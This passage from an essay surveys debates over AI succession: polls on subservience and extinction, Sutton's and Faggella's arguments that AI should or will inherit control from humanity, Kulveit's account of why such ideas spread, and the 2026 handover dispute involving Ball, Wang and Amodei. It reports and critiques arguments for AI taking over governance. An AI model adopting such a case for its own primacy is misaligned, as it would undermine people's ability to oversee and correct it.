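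A 2023 Sentience Institute survey, cited in *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), came closer to asking about rank. In it, 85% of Americans said that AIs should remain subservient to humans, and 71% said that sentient AIs deserve respectful treatment. If the same people answered both questions, at least 56% agreed with both statements. That position is easy to hold about something like a dog. It would be much harder to defend if the AIs could reason and make their own plans, because keeping such beings permanently subservient is close to what Aristotle recommended for slaves.

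Other polls measure what people expect or fear. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. Of these, 27% thought humanity would likely go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. "Don't care" overstates this result, since a voter who listed prices and healthcare might still care a good deal about extinction. Voters who expect extinction but rank other issues higher have not consented to it either.

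In a YouGov survey, 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race, as were 43% of those who had ever worked in the technology industry. That group is far too broad to show what AI researchers think, but the result does not suggest that technical experience makes people less concerned.

These polls are mostly American, and none of them describes a successor that people might admire. Still, anyone who wants AI to stay under human control presumably does not want it to replace humanity. An AI developer that began replacing humanity now could not claim that even a majority of Americans agreed to it.

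### The case for succession

Some people who work on AI do favour succession, or at least think that humans should accept it. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner who helped to found reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn from rewards, gave his argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
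2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates.
3. They will not stop at the human level, so they will build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to humans enhanced by AI, is inevitable. He is predicting who will hold power, and none of his premises implies that humans will die out or that the result will be good. His fourth premise, that the most intelligent beings eventually gain the most power, is the weakest. Slave owners were no more intelligent than the people they enslaved, and a company's owner can be much less intelligent than its engineers. His first premise, that the world doesn't agree on how it should be run, explains why a ban on superintelligence would be hard to negotiate, but countries have sometimes limited dangerous technologies without such agreement.

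Sutton approves of succession for a different reason. He sees the shift from beings that reproduce to beings that are designed as a great stage in the history of the universe, and thinks humans can be proud of starting it. He has also compared AIs to children, who need guidance but "grow into their own beings". Parents generally hope their children will outlive them and take over from them. But a mother only has the right to leave her child her own house, not her neighbour's, and most of the people whose world the machines would inherit had no part in making the machines.

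Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who founded an AI market-research firm, wants people to build what he calls a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly prefer that it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He has also described it as "above man as man is above rodents". In June 2025 he held a symposium on the idea in a San Francisco mansion, which *Wired* covered. He argued there that a successor would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new kinds of experience. He thinks most of what is valuable in the universe is still undiscovered, and that humans should build something that can find it.

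Faggella's definition concerns control of the future, so it belongs with the "control" successionism that Rudolf Laine separates from the belief that a world without humans could be better. Faggella told *Wired* that his group did not advocate destroying humanity and, if anything, wanted AI progress to slow down so that it went in the right direction. His condition that a successor be conscious would also rule out the planet of unfeeling machines that hedonists think worthless. But the definition doesn't specify whose preference counts, so it doesn't settle what a machine may do if Faggella would gladly hand it the future and his neighbour would not.

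### Why such views might spread

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", thinks ideas that present AI succession as noble or inevitable are attractive because they relieve a painful tension. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), he points out that most people who build advanced AI know the argument that it could escape human control, and also want to think of themselves as good. They may feel sad that machines will make human achievements seem less important, and they may want to be on the winning side of history. Successionist ideas let them see themselves as heroes and give them a reason not to grieve. Kulveit expects the tension to be strongest among people closest to the work, and he thinks ideas that relieve it will spread whether or not they are true.

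Kulveit identifies several older ideas that a successionist can combine. Disgust at human cruelty makes our disappearance seem less tragic. Opposition to racism can become opposition to "speciesism" against machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec's description of future machines as "mind children" presents them as our heirs. Talk of an arc of progress makes resistance look pointless. Kulveit illustrates these ideas with quotations, but he doesn't measure how many AI developers hold them or whether those developers felt any tension before adopting them. A survey of developers could address both questions.

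A commenter on the essay objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about the spread of beliefs in AI doom. He calls successionist ideologies "false and dangerous" and lists some direct arguments against them in an appendix. One is that humans could become much wiser, individually and collectively, before deciding whether to hand anything over.

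The commenter is right that explaining why a belief spreads does not refute it. A frightened patient may trust a vaccine because she needs comfort, and the vaccine may still work. But if people in AI have a strong motive to approve of succession, their approval is weaker evidence that succession would be good. The same is true of other people's opposition, since humans have an obvious motive to think that nothing should replace them.

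### The dispute over a handover

In autumn 2026 the argument moved to whether people would, or should, hand control to AI systems. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, published "The Silent Consensus" on his site Hyperdimensional. The title refers to a belief that humans will inevitably lose their primacy over world affairs, which some who hold it welcome and others are resigned to. He describes much the same route as "Gradual Disempowerment", in which competition pushes owners to let AI systems run their companies.

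Ball rejects this future, though he admits it is hard to describe how humans would stay in charge of vastly superhuman machines. He argues that primacy belongs to humans because they built civilisation, and that a citizen doesn't lose his standing when his neighbour has better judgement. The second argument is a good reason for humans to keep a say in their own lives but a poor one for giving them the only say, because machines might have standing too if it doesn't depend on cleverness. His claim that the belief is common is also hard to check. He treats people's silence about it as evidence, but they would be just as silent if few of them believed it.

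Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, took a similar position in November. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his post: "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." In the same post, he found it hard to imagine humans controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He thought a better future was possible if the whole industry changed course. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg had asked AI companies to devote most of their computing power to serving customers instead of to self-improving AI.

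Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined the dispute later that month, after Axios published a story about opinion inside his company based on unnamed sources. He wrote that people should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, according to *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of Axios's follow-up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes more of the reply on thezvi. In it, Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" and compared rule by AI to autocracy, which its defenders have always called more decisive than democracy. Axios had also cited an Anthropic slide from several years earlier that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", but Mowshowitz found Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements.

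Amodei distinguished governing from particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, in which he thought giving AI more autonomy would often save lives. He wanted limits even in those jobs, and said Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for its model Claude to build its own successors without meaningful human supervision. The distinction is reasonable, but it does not resolve Ball's worry, because a company could give AI one job after another until no person was in charge.

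This quarrel was about loss of primacy, and the statements by Ball, Wang and Amodei do not show whether the industry at large supports or opposes human extinction. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft had addressed replacement more directly a year earlier. Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI Chief, Mustafa Suleyman, says "it's crazy to actually declare"* quotes him saying that superintelligence should not be about replacing or threatening our species. He added that he saw many signs that people did not always agree, but he named nobody.

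An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" gave a reason to discount all these declarations. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that "it is easy to be against handoff in principle", but that organisations which bet on the machine future have done best, and that organisations end up hastening it whatever their original aims. If he is right, an executive could sincerely oppose a handover and still run a company that brings it closer. Mowshowitz knows of only one plan that avoids a handover without being at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that, after Wang's post, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence.
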